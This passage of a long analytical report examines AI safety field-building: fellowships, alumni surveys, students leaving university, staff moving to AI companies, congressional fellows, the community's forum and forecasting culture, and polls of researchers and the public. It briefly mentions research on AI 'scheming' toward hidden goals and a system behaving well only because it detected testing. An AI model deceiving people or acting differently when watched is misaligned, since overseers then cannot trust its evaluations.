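Clay arrived at his 80 percent figure quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement of who counted, and told a surprised reader that he had been "eyeballing it a bit". He also included only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who have left the field have less reason to mention it. He found that most of those still in AI safety worked for non-profits. He lists the effect of fellows' academic backgrounds on their careers as an open question, so his figures cannot show whether the path works better for students from Harvard than for students from Ohio State.

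MATS also surveyed its alumni in 2025, but the 123 respondents were self-selected and the analysis of their jobs is unreliable. For the most recent group, the survey's table shows 94 percent at an AI safety organisation and 100 percent at a leading AI company. The accompanying text gives a range of 50 to over 80 percent for AI safety organisations. The alumni's answers about what they had gained are more useful. Thirty-two named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A MATS fellowship seems to help people partly by reassuring their next employer, as a degree from a famous university does.

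To make such reassurance easier to pass on, Kairos is testing Talent Commons, a database in which organisations can exchange information about participants and job applicants. People can read their own profiles and opt out at any time. The database could help an unknown student from an obscure university. But it could also let every employer in a small field learn of a bad impression someone made at one workshop, and a student who needs a job may not feel free to opt out.

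Kairos estimates that its most promising participants, such as the top tenth of people in SPAR and the top 30 percent of student organisers in its Pathfinder programme, take five to nine months to have an impact. Kairos decides who counts as promising, so if its staff treat speed as a sign of promise, the estimate will be short however long everybody else takes. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative likewise says that it is "not uncommon" for top talent to go from vague interest to a full-time job in six to 12 months. Both may be right about the best students, but their estimates are not a good guide for ordinary group members.

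Some people doubt that even this is quick enough. A reader of Bergal's article guessed that half of those who start working on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at AI research, and so favored spending less on beginners. Another replied that very little of people's impact comes from their research, and that explaining the dangers matters more.

A third reader had met dozens of people with experience in fields such as public health who seemed under pressure to work on AI regardless of their skills or interests. Someone replied that Kairos words some of its rejection emails to nudge people towards other options, while trying not to discourage good applicants who underrate themselves. This is considerate, but a rejection email comes late for someone who has already left a job they were good at.

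### What the 2023 survey can show

University groups are known as a route into the field partly because of a 2023 survey. Open Philanthropy asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, which four things had mattered most to their careers. Bergal reports that 82 of them, or 25 percent, named a university group. Sixty-six named 80,000 Hours, 38 named effective altruism conferences and 37 named Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing.

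Groups therefore top the list, as the AI Safety Seeding Initiative points out, but the ranking depends on how Bergal's team sorted the answers. The team counted all university groups as one item but counted each writer separately. Yudkowsky, William MacAskill, Peter Singer, Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and the blogger Scott Alexander together received 101 mentions for their writing. Some respondents probably named more than one of them, but books and blogs might well have come first if the team had counted them as a single item.

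The survey is also better evidence about effective altruism clubs than about today's AI safety groups. It mainly recorded influences from 2020 to 2022, when few AI safety groups existed, and Bergal believes that before 2023 many more people came to the field through effective altruism. She also says her team found some respondents through organisations that do this kind of recruiting. Because a funder asked the questions, respondents may also have thought first of things it funded.

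In Open Philanthropy's earlier survey, from 2020, about half of the influences people listed had no clear link to effective altruism. These included "my mom" and a naturally altruistic character.

A survey of people who stayed in the field cannot show what share of university group members enter it. Suppose that 400 people work in the field and 100 of them credit a university group. If those groups had 1,000 members in total, one in ten entered the field; if they had 20,000, one in 200 did. The survey would give the same result in both cases because it excludes members who chose other careers, such as teaching or banking.

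Suppose that 70 of the 100 would have found the field anyway, through a book or a friend. The groups then added only 30 people, or 3 percent of the members if there were 1,000. If only ten would have found it anyway, the groups added 90. Respondents can only guess whether they would have found the field without a group. The survey also misses anyone who might have worked on AI safety but met the local group and disliked it.

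To measure conversion, a group would have to record everyone who came to its first meeting and find out years later what they were doing. Finding out what people would have done otherwise is harder. The MATS fellowship is well placed to study this because so many people apply. It could compare applicants who narrowly received an offer with those who narrowly missed one. If most of the second group also ended up in AI safety, the fellowship would be choosing people who were already headed there.

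### Leaving university early

Adam Kaufman joined a reading group that Harvard's AI safety club ran, and made most of his close friends there. At a retreat he talked in a hot tub to Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, and he thinks the conversation probably led to his job. He worked at Redwood through MATS, enjoyed it so much that he took time off from Harvard, and has been at Redwood since.

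In August 2025 Forbes presented Kaufman as one of several Harvard and MIT students who had left university because they feared AI. It also described Alice Blair, who had started at MIT in 2023 and left because she worried she might not live to graduate. She became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety. According to Forbes, Kaufman's brother, roommate and girlfriend had taken leave from Harvard for similar reasons, and all three were working at OpenAI.

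These cases are real, but people's reasons are often mixed. Kaufman was worried about AI, but by Bergal's account he also had friends in the field, a job he liked and an employer who wanted him. Others in her article were away from their studies only briefly. Max Nadeau took a semester off from Harvard for an internship at Redwood and later graduated. Marius Hobbhahn paused his doctorate to join MATS, then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception.

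There is much less evidence that more students are leaving university because of AI. Kairos writes that many more people are making risky moves into AI safety, "such as dropping out of university to pursue direct work", but it does not name or count them. Marketplace met Skye Gunasekaran, a researcher at a software company, at a picnic in San Francisco in 2026. She was having doubts about her plans for a PhD, but doubts like hers do not show that more students are leaving. To show that, universities would have to report how many students leave each year because of AI, and even those figures would include some who left to start AI companies.

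Leaving university makes more sense for a student with a job offer and the right to return than for one with a place on a ten-week fellowship and no plan for afterwards. The decision also depends heavily on how soon the student expects a catastrophe. Elliot Callender, a protest organiser at the same picnic, said that he now steps onto crosswalks while cars are still coming, reasoning that a tiny risk of death matters less if he does not have long to live anyway. A student who leaves university for the same reason will regret it if the forecast is wrong.

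### Working for the companies

Gabriel Wu used to direct Harvard's AI safety club and now works on alignment at OpenAI. Neel Nanda went to Anthropic before he joined Google DeepMind. Critics find it strange that a movement that fears what these companies are building supplies them with some of their most capable staff through its clubs, retreats and fellowships.

Safety work can also make AI systems more useful, and therefore easier to sell. The clearest case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Jan Leike helped to develop at DeepMind after his time at FHI. It made chatbots better at following instructions, which was a step towards alignment and a large part of why they became popular.

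People who defend company jobs answer that somebody has to make these systems safer, and that this is easier with access to the newest ones. Staff can also warn about the dangers. Jacob Coxon's warning drew so much attention partly because he was resigning from Anthropic, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had already asked the White House to slow their companies down. These cases suggest that people can work for an AI company and still criticise it, although writing a public letter is much easier than deciding not to release a product.

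Another common defence is that the work would go ahead without them. William Chang, a doctoral student who founded a machine-learning group at UCLA, described the competition in the Daily Bruin's *UCLA's AI company ties come with responsibility. Researchers must reckon with that* (2026): "If OpenAI isn't developing the new insane chatbot, somebody else will." That may be true, but it also applies to safety jobs. If a company can easily replace someone who builds its models, it can probably replace someone who tests them, in which case the recruit is not reducing the danger much either. The defence works best for people who would do the safety job with more skill or courage than whoever would otherwise be hired.

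It is not clear how many recruits end up building the technology. Clay estimated that about 30 of his 647 fellows, or 4.5 percent, worked at the leading AI companies outside their safety teams. Some of them may work in policy or operations rather than research. The total at the companies, including safety teams, must be higher.

Gabriel Mukobi defends his Stanford group by arguing that one more builder makes little difference among so many. If 20,000 people were building advanced AI and 1,000 were working on its safety, a programme that sent 100 people to each side would enlarge the first group by 0.5 percent and the second by 10 percent. Clay's figures suggest that the real ratio is far more favourable to safety. But the defence depends on the assumption that a safety researcher's work does not also speed up the builders, which the critics dispute.

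The funders do not seem especially keen to fill the companies' vacancies. Bergal argues that many new recruits at organisations such as Redwood, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic's safety teams would do more good by starting or joining projects that bring in other people. One of her readers hoped that recent recruitment would lead few people to work at the companies, and called this "a plus not a minus".

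### Fellows in Congress

Critics have a different complaint about jobs in government, which is that donors are placing advisers with one particular worry where laws are made. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that recruits and trains them. Critics feared that the fellows would focus lawmakers on distant catastrophes and steer them towards licensing rules that might suit AI companies with ties to Open Philanthropy.

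Horizon replied that its fellowship was not meant to promote particular policies and that it did not select applicants for believing in long-term risks from AI. Scientific societies have funded similar fellowships for scientists to work in Congress since the 1970s, because members' offices have small budgets and few staff who understand technical subjects. Fellows have no vote, and members of Congress can ignore their advice.

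That answers the suggestion of a secret takeover better than the worry about influence. An office that cannot afford its own AI expert will rely on one it gets for free, and a donor who pays for many such experts affects which subjects Congress has help with, even without giving anyone instructions. Horizon could select people with a wide range of views and still leave Congress with more advice on advanced AI than on, say, housing.

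Politico's article established who paid the fellows and where they worked, but not that they changed a law. Testing that would require comparing the bills and hearings of offices that took a fellow with those of similar offices that did not. This would be difficult because a senator who already worries about AI is more likely to ask for a fellow who knows about it. In the meantime, offices could reasonably disclose who pays their fellows and keep those fellows away from decisions that affect the donor's investments.

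## How the community forms and checks its beliefs

A congressional office that takes advice on AI from a fellow also relies on the people who shaped the fellow's views. Many of those people argue on internet forums, publish their own estimates of the probability of catastrophe and write papers that no journal has reviewed. Scholars study groups like this using the terms "epistemic community" and "epistemic culture", neither of which implies that a group's beliefs are true or false.

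### Two ways to describe a group of experts

The political scientist Peter Haas popularised the term "epistemic community" in 1992, in work on how experts influence international politics. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), which applies the idea to AI researchers, stresses that members must be professionals with recognised expertise in their subject. *The Influence of Epistemic Communities on International Political Negotiations* (2023) explains that, for Haas, shared standards for judging claims distinguish an epistemic community from a social movement or an interest group. Members also share a reason for entering politics, usually to improve human well-being. They lose authority if their advice goes beyond their expertise.

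AI safety fits this description only in part. Its members share a purpose, and some, such as Stuart Russell, are recognised experts on AI. But expertise in building AI is not the same as expertise in whether AI will end humanity, and people in the field still disagree about what evidence would settle that question.

A later scholar, Cross, argued that a community's influence depends mainly on its unity and less on its expertise. She thought experts have the most influence when the issue is uncertain and prominent, when the policy field is coherent, and when they have access to decision-makers, get involved early or while the questions are still technical, and are more credible and united than their rivals. The AI safety community met more of these conditions after the release of ChatGPT, because the issue became prominent and donors were paying for advisers in Washington. If Cross is right,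 a community can gain influence because its members agree, even if what they agree on is false.

The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina studied how scientists work from day to day. Her 1999 book *Epistemic Cultures* compared particle physicists, who work in huge teams and spend much of their time studying the errors of their own detectors, with molecular biologists, who work in small laboratories and often respond to a failed experiment by trying a variation. Both groups produce reliable knowledge, so the term "epistemic culture" is neutral when applied to AI safety, but describing the field's habits can suggest where mistakes are likely to get through.

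### The study by Ahmed and her colleagues

The fullest attempt at such a description is "Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety" by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang. It appeared in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal *First Monday*. Ahmed and colleagues asked how the AI safety community develops and maintains itself through social, intellectual and organisational practices.

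Ahmed had met members of the community at events while she was a graduate student at Berkeley. They seemed to her a tight cluster outside the mainstream, and when Sam Bankman-Fried began giving them money in 2022, she wanted to see what they would do with it. She says in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, that her team started by looking at the grants made by Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. They then analysed four "core sites". The announcement of a talk at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, lists these as web forums and career advising; forecasting; safety research; and prize competitions.

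Some researchers conclude that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one community, whose recruitment and research reinforce each other. Forums and career advice bring in people who write papers and forecasts, and their work attracts more people and money. Members then take the community's ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

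The study describes and analyzes the community but does not test whether its claims are true. By design, it also does not examine parallel communities such as AI ethics in depth, so readers can't tell which of these habits are unusual. Starting from one donor's grants probably made that donor's circle look more central than it was. Ahmed herself gives a reason to think so in Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, where she recalls that some recipients were computer science professors who thought of the money as just another grant and used it to get out of teaching for a semester.

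The special issue criticises insular research, but its editors told Hendrix that contributors reviewed one another's papers, several of which had struggled to get published. The editors said that earlier reviewers had discouraged authors from writing about power or criticising the computing community. That may well be true, but AI safety researchers also turned to sympathetic colleagues for review when they felt academia did not understand them.

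### Forums and career advice

Anyone can post an argument on LessWrong without a degree or an editor's approval. Readers vote and comment on it, and it gains credit when respected members praise it or build on it. The Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot, requires "significant trust" from existing members, which people can earn by posting good work on LessWrong. A job in alignment is not enough, according to Transformer. This system lets an unknown student get ahead of a professor on merit. But newcomers might need to challenge the views of the same people who judge their work, and some effective altruists worry that votes reward beliefs members already share.

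Career advice helps spread a claim. 80,000 Hours ranks problems much as Holden Karnofsky did at Open Philanthropy, and Ahmed's team found that it rated AI safety as important, neglected and open to progress. A reader who agreed could use its job board to apply to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or the British government, and might then persuade colleagues there. The advice helped make the problem less neglected, and by 2024 Ahmed could argue that it was no longer neglected at all because so much money had arrived.

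Ahmed kept meeting people in effective altruism merchandise who told her they liked the community but did not agree with all its ideas. High attendance at a retreat is therefore weak evidence that everyone there expects a catastrophe.

### Forecasts

Forecasting turns an argument into a date or a probability. People trust a forecast because of the forecaster's record or because the model behind it looks careful, and it spreads easily because a number fits in a headline. Anyone can also check a forecaster's probabilities, which is an advantage over ordinary punditry. If someone gives many events a 70 percent chance, about seven in ten of them should happen. But nobody can check a forecast of human extinction this way, so a good record on elections or AI benchmarks offers only indirect support for such a forecast.

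Some effective altruists complain that their community puts numbers with little basis into a simple model and presents the alarming result as a forecast. One of their examples is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, which 80,000 Hours chose for the first video on its new channel. According to these critics, the forecasters replied that a bad model is better than no model. That answer is fair for readers who examine the assumptions, but most people who watch a video will remember only the date.

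Forecasting has also produced results the community might not have wanted. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records on other questions) estimated the chance of various catastrophes. The superforecasters gave much lower estimates than the experts.

Forecasts of human-level AI also depend heavily on who is asked. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports that in 2024 the median date was 2047 in a survey of 1,714 AI researchers, but 2031 among 154 people on the forecasting site Metaculus and 2032 among 313 on Manifold, a prediction market. The three groups may have defined human-level AI somewhat differently, but a student who hears only from people who use forecasting sites could easily mistake 2031 for the expert consensus.

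In 2024, Ahmed wondered what people who expected either utopia or disaster within three to five years would say once that time had passed. The first of those deadlines falls in 2027. If a deadline passes with neither outcome, a community that values forecasting should trust the people who predicted it a little less, although the failed prediction would not prove that AI is safe.

### Research papers

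Much of the field's research first appears as a forum post or a preprint, a paper put online before peer review. This work gains credit through attention on social media and its authors' reputations. Most of machine learning now works this way. Adam Gleave, the founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before the conference starts. Ideas also spread through institutions. *A genealogy of AI safety* maps 17 research directions across about 115 organisations, including funders, training programmes, companies and government bodies.

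AI safety researchers have some extra reasons to skip peer review. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, listed the explanations he had heard from researchers outside academia. Some said they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and others said they were too busy. Another explanation was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

In 2025, researchers warned that studies of "scheming", in which an AI system pursues hidden goals, could repeat the mistakes scientists made about 50 years ago when they tried to teach apes language. These studies come mostly from a small, overlapping set of authors who already believe that very powerful AI may arrive soon, and who may therefore read a plan into behaviour that has a more ordinary explanation. The critics take the risk seriously themselves, which is why they want stronger evidence.

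AI companies have the opposite incentive. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Another former employee said people avoided projects they did not expect to be cleared for publication. Independent researchers may therefore overstate some dangers while companies understate others, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

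Some funding for the research also comes through ordinary academic channels. Ahmed mentions a pool of about $20 million for AI safety grants through the National Science Foundation, the American government's main funder of basic science outside medicine. She objects that it makes contested work seem respectable. But applicants for such grants have to convince reviewers from outside their own circle, and critics of the forums say they want that kind of review.

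### Prizes

Funders can use prizes to put questions to strangers. Winning gives an entry credibility and brings it new readers. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered large sums for arguments that would change its own probability estimates about AI, but FTX collapsed within two months. Open Philanthropy held a similar contest in 2023, and several winning essays argued that the danger was less likely or further away than many in the community believed.

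This is better than paying only people who agree, but the funder still chooses the question and the judges. A funder who runs a contest about how soon AI will match human beings invites many answers, but has already decided that this is the question to spend money on. Someone who thinks the money should go to tenants harmed by housing algorithms has little reason to enter.

### Counting the same evidence twice

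Suppose a student thinks there is a 5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 19. She reads a persuasive forum post and decides she would be twice as likely to see an argument this good if a catastrophe were coming as if one were not. Her odds double to 2 to 19, or about 10 percent.

At a meeting she hears that three respected members are very worried. She thinks each of them is twice as likely to be worried if the danger is real as if it isn't. If they reached their views independently, she should double her odds three more times, to 16 to 19, or about 46 percent. But if all three are worried because they read the same post, she has already counted their evidence and should stay near 10 percent.

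Now suppose she wrongly treats them as independent and tells the group her estimate is 46 percent. The next newcomer starts at 5 percent, reads the post and hears four worried members instead of three.

| Stage | Treating members as independent | If all relied on the same post |
|---|---|---|
| Student before reading | 5% | 5% |
| Student after reading the post | 10% | 10% |
| Student after hearing three members | 46% | 10% |
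| Next newcomer, after the post and four members | 63% | 10% |

The group becomes more worried with each recruit, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI. A group of sceptics who have all read the same good rebuttal can become more sceptical in the same way.

Updating on other people's views is often sensible. One member may have run experiments on deceptive models, and another may have seen a company's unpublished tests. The student would be foolish to ignore what they think. Even members who started from the same post may have spent months looking for holes in it, so their confidence is some evidence about the argument, though weaker than separate evidence would be. She should write down her own estimate before the meeting, then ask members why they are worried before asking how worried they are.

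Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the risks of advanced AI, and five to six months later 51 percent reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, according to *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*. Any who had heard a good argument for the first time were right to take it into account. But anyone who then cited those researchers as independent support for Gates's arguments would be counting the arguments twice.

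*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that AI experts who knew more safety concepts tended to see more risk. Of those surveyed, 63 percent did not know the term "instrumental convergence". The study suggests that some experts may be sceptical because they don't know the arguments. The correlation could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and people who find the first few articles unconvincing tend to stop. To separate these explanations, one could give randomly chosen experts the best arguments on both sides and see how their estimates of the risk changed.

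The student may also be wrong about what the group believes. In *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, alignment researchers generally rejected the idea that safety work and making AI more capable were mutually exclusive, but predicted that their community would accept it. Someone who deferred to the community on this point could have adopted a view most of its members did not hold.

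### An "alternate universe" without academics

Paul Edwards, who helped start Stanford's class on human extinction, called the forums an "alternate universe" where academics take no part. He exaggerated a little, since professors such as Krueger do post there. But Krueger has written that some of the forum's claims, such as the claim that AI systems will be "rational agents", lead established academics to think its users know little and are very sure of themselves.

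Transformer describes a field in which researchers, funders and company staff often live together, date one another and work in a few buildings in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Relying on reputation saves them time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, said that an applicant he already knew was "just so much easier" to assess than a stranger. But favoring people he knew could have meant missing a stranger who would have told him that his project was a bad idea.

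Fashions can spread quickly under these conditions. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, blamed Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers around them for the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability. Researchers who study language processing complained that newcomers to the subject kept rediscovering published methods. The academics Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked that students needed advisers, funders needed people to fund, and "There is free pizza." Google DeepMind later pulled back from some mechanistic interpretability work, so researchers can change direction, though perhaps only after the field has trained many young people in the old approach.

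Defenders of the forums reply that peer review is slow and often poor. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and so many were having ChatGPT do their reviews that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, publicly condemned the practice. An author on LessWrong can get a detailed objection the same day, from someone who would never be invited to review for a journal.

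Speed is a good reason to publish on a forum first, but it does not explain why so few authors later submit the work to a journal. The value of open comment also depends on who comments. A hundred readers may catch an error in the algebra but fail to question a premise they all share.

Another reply is that the community's donors pay people to criticise it. The prizes are one example. Another is Transformer, which published the complaints about free pizza and groupthink and whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. This is strong evidence that donors tolerate some criticism. *Democratising Risk* asks for more than that, including whistleblower protection, open funding decisions and less reliance on a few rich donors, which would help critics whom the donors do not want to pay.

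Experts in the field also disagree more than its reputation suggests. Euan McLean interviewed 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked them to give their own views instead of deferring to others. He found more opposition to the standard views than he had expected. Seven accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, while two explicitly rejected it. Seven thought the first human-level AI would resemble today's language models, and four expected something quite different. When he asked about the movement's mistakes, common answers included insularity, too much theory and not enough independent thought.

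McLean warns that his sample was not representative. Everyone he approached took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and he could not get an interview with anyone at Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which several of his interviewees criticised. His interviews are good evidence that the community is not a cult reciting one doctrine, but much weaker evidence that it listens to people who think its basic worry is mistaken, because he did not interview any such people.

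### New standards and older conferences

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) calls for researchers to disclose more of their work, because it is hard to prove that something will not happen. A system that passes a thousand tests may fail the next one, or may have behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested. The paper proposes a code of eight principles, a scoring guide that journals and funders could use, and four levels of disclosure for results that are too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish in full.

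Navaie also scored ten alignment papers as a pilot. Nine seriously discussed their limitations and four reported worst-case or adversarial results, but only one met his standard for transparency. None cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. With only ten papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28 percent, and Navaie did all the scoring himself. A paper also can't cite a replication done after it was published, so the pilot is weak evidence of how often other researchers check a result later.

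The code is strictest about claims that a system is safe. Navaie thinks reviewers should examine these claims as though they were false. The warning about ape research is a reason to treat claims that a system is scheming the same way. If reviewers are strict about only one kind of claim, the published evidence will be biased towards the other.

Mainstream conferences offer a more familiar check. In 2021 Andrus and colleagues found that workshops on AI safety had become regular events at NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI, three of the largest AI conferences. There has since been enough formally reviewed work for *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) to survey it without covering the forums, though it acknowledges that this leaves out a significant part of the field. Saphra, who works at Harvard, calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Krueger says most academics in those departments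 dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently.

As a result, more research probably reaches outside reviewers. But forum posts and preprints may have multiplied even faster, in which case a smaller share of the field's work would go through peer review than in 2021.

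## How far the concern spread, and why it began at elite universities

Conference papers and forum posts show how much people write about AI catastrophe, but not how many people worry about it. That number depends on whether worrying means belonging to an AI safety group, thinking that AI could cause a catastrophe, or ranking that danger above other problems. These don't always go together. A mathematics student might join a reading group because she enjoys the puzzles, while another student who has never heard of the group might suspect that AI could kill everyone but still worry more about finding a job.

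### Students

In autumn 2022, about 130 students enrolled in the introductory courses of the Harvard and MIT AI safety groups. Far more students seem to have shared some of the groups' concern. In April 2024, the Harvard Undergraduate Association sent every undergraduate at the college a survey on AI. *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) uses 273 of the 326 responses, excluding those from students who failed a trick question.

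About 40 percent of the Harvard undergraduates surveyed agreed with the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023, which the survey quoted word for word. If that share holds for all of Harvard's roughly 7,000 undergraduates, nearly 3,000 agreed, many times more than the campus group could have taught.

In the survey, students could also write down their biggest concerns about generative AI. Of 134 answers sorted by hand, 44 were about job loss and nine were about extinction. Overreliance on AI, misinformation, misuse and inequality each came up more often than extinction. These answers are consistent with the 40 percent figure, because someone who thinks there is a 2 percent chance of extinction may want governments to work on it and still expect to lose a job to AI first.

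Two of the four authors belonged to Harvard's AI safety group, so they had some reason to want a high number. But they published every question, along with the low count of answers about extinction. The sample is a bigger problem, because computer science students were overrepresented and students who had taken a class on AI were significantly more likely to agree with the statement. The true share at Harvard in 2024 may therefore have been somewhat below 40 percent.

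Few young Americans name AI when asked about national problems in general. For its *Survey of Young Americans' Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2026), Harvard's Institute of Politics (IOP) asked 2,018 Americans aged 18 to 29 which national issue concerned them most. Economic issues came first with 28 percent, then war with 17 percent. Crime had its own category with only 1 percent, but AI had none, so any answers naming it must be among the 11 percent of "other mentions". The institute ran the survey in March and April 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face and the alarm of that September.

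Young people express strong feelings about AI when pollsters ask, but many of these feelings concern work and school. In Harvard IOP's *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025), 45 percent of college students expected AI to take away more opportunities than it created for them, and 16 percent expected the opposite. A Gallup survey of Generation Z, which K-12 Dive reported in April 2026, found that the share who felt angry about AI had risen from 22 to 31 percent in a year, while the share who felt excited had fallen from 36 to 22 percent. Some of the angry respondents may later join AI safety groups, but others may only resent classmates who use chatbots to write their essays.

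### AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, so they don't reflect almost two years of rapid progress. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 10 percent replied, and the analysis used 1,580 people's answers, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the results.

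The researchers estimated the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for the 2023 survey. The mean rose by only about two percentage points, so the change was probably smaller than the doubled median suggests. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in the middle of the sample can move the median from 5 to 10.

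Across the three versions of the question AI Impacts used, 51 percent of the researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of one of these outcomes, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. Yet when AI Impacts asked about particular scenarios for the next 30 years, 83 percent considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 percent for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. The researchers also disagreed about slowing down. About a third would have been most optimistic if AI developed more slowly over the next five years, and another third if it developed faster.

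Another survey seems at first to contradict these results. In summer 2024, a team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, partly to find out whether the "few powerful voices" in the public debate spoke for the rest (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). In response to an open question about their main worry, only 3 percent named existential risk, Portfolio reports.

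In an article titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Ananya Karanam, one of the team, answered that the survey "suggests not". That goes too far, because the survey shows only that very few researchers put existential risk first. A researcher who gives extinction a 10 percent chance but worries more about deepfakes this year would be among the 97 percent in the London survey and the worried half in the AI Impacts survey.

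The wording of the AI Impacts survey may have raised respondents' estimates of the risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and refused to take part because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If many sceptics did the same, the respondents would be more worried than the profession as a whole. In the most extreme case, where everyone who ignored the invitation would have answered below 10 percent, only about one researcher in 20 would put the risk at 10 percent or more.

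That case is very unlikely, since people ignore surveys for many reasons, but it shows how much the results depend on those who didn't reply. The London survey has the same weakness, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* puts its response rate at 4 percent, compared with 15 percent for AI Impacts' own 2023 survey. The AI Impacts sample may also understate concern, because it probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to at the conferences AI Impacts used to choose whom to survey.

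Experts also use "catastrophe" for much smaller disasters than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if things continued as usual. More than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses was enough to count as catastrophic, so these ratings don't show that any of the experts expected human extinction. With realistic precautions, five risks stayed above 10 percent, including cyberattacks and weapons, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment.

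There is little evidence yet of what researchers have thought since September 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), in Romanian, reports that the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 of them in the first nine days of October. Thirty percent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 percent found it somewhat plausible. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The sample is so small that these percentages could easily be off by nine or ten points, even if it was random.

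### The public and the alarm of September 2026

The only direct comparison suggests that elite universities were not unusually quick to accept the argument, because their students agreed with it less than the public did. In July 2023 the polling company YouGov read the same one-sentence statement to 1,001 American voters, and 70 percent agreed, compared with about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates the following spring. Kestin and Soares (2026) compare the two results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, and warn that the surveys differed in timing and context. The gap is large, though, and the students answered later, when AI was more capable. Most of the public seems to have agreed, at least mildly, without a student group to persuade them.

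Later national polls worded the question differently. The table gives three examples, from SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

| Date | Americans asked | Subject of the question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely | SmarterArticles |
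| 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely | Jain |
| 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate | The Blaze |

The pollsters asked different people different questions, so the table's figures don't show that half of those who feared extinction in October 2025 had changed their minds by June and then changed them back. "Moderate risk" is also much easier to agree to than "likely". To show that the events of September raised the number of believers, a poll would have to ask the same question before and after them.

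The June poll is more useful for separating belief from priorities. Only 6 percent of voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct but left it out, and only about one in 14 of those who expected extinction included it. People may not believe what they tell pollsters about extinction, or they may think they can do nothing about it.

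Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September prompted the concern, although similar earlier warnings had attracted far less attention. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), by Fortune's business editor, compares Coxon's post with those from two earlier resignations. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 and wrote that "the world is in peril", had about one million views in two days.

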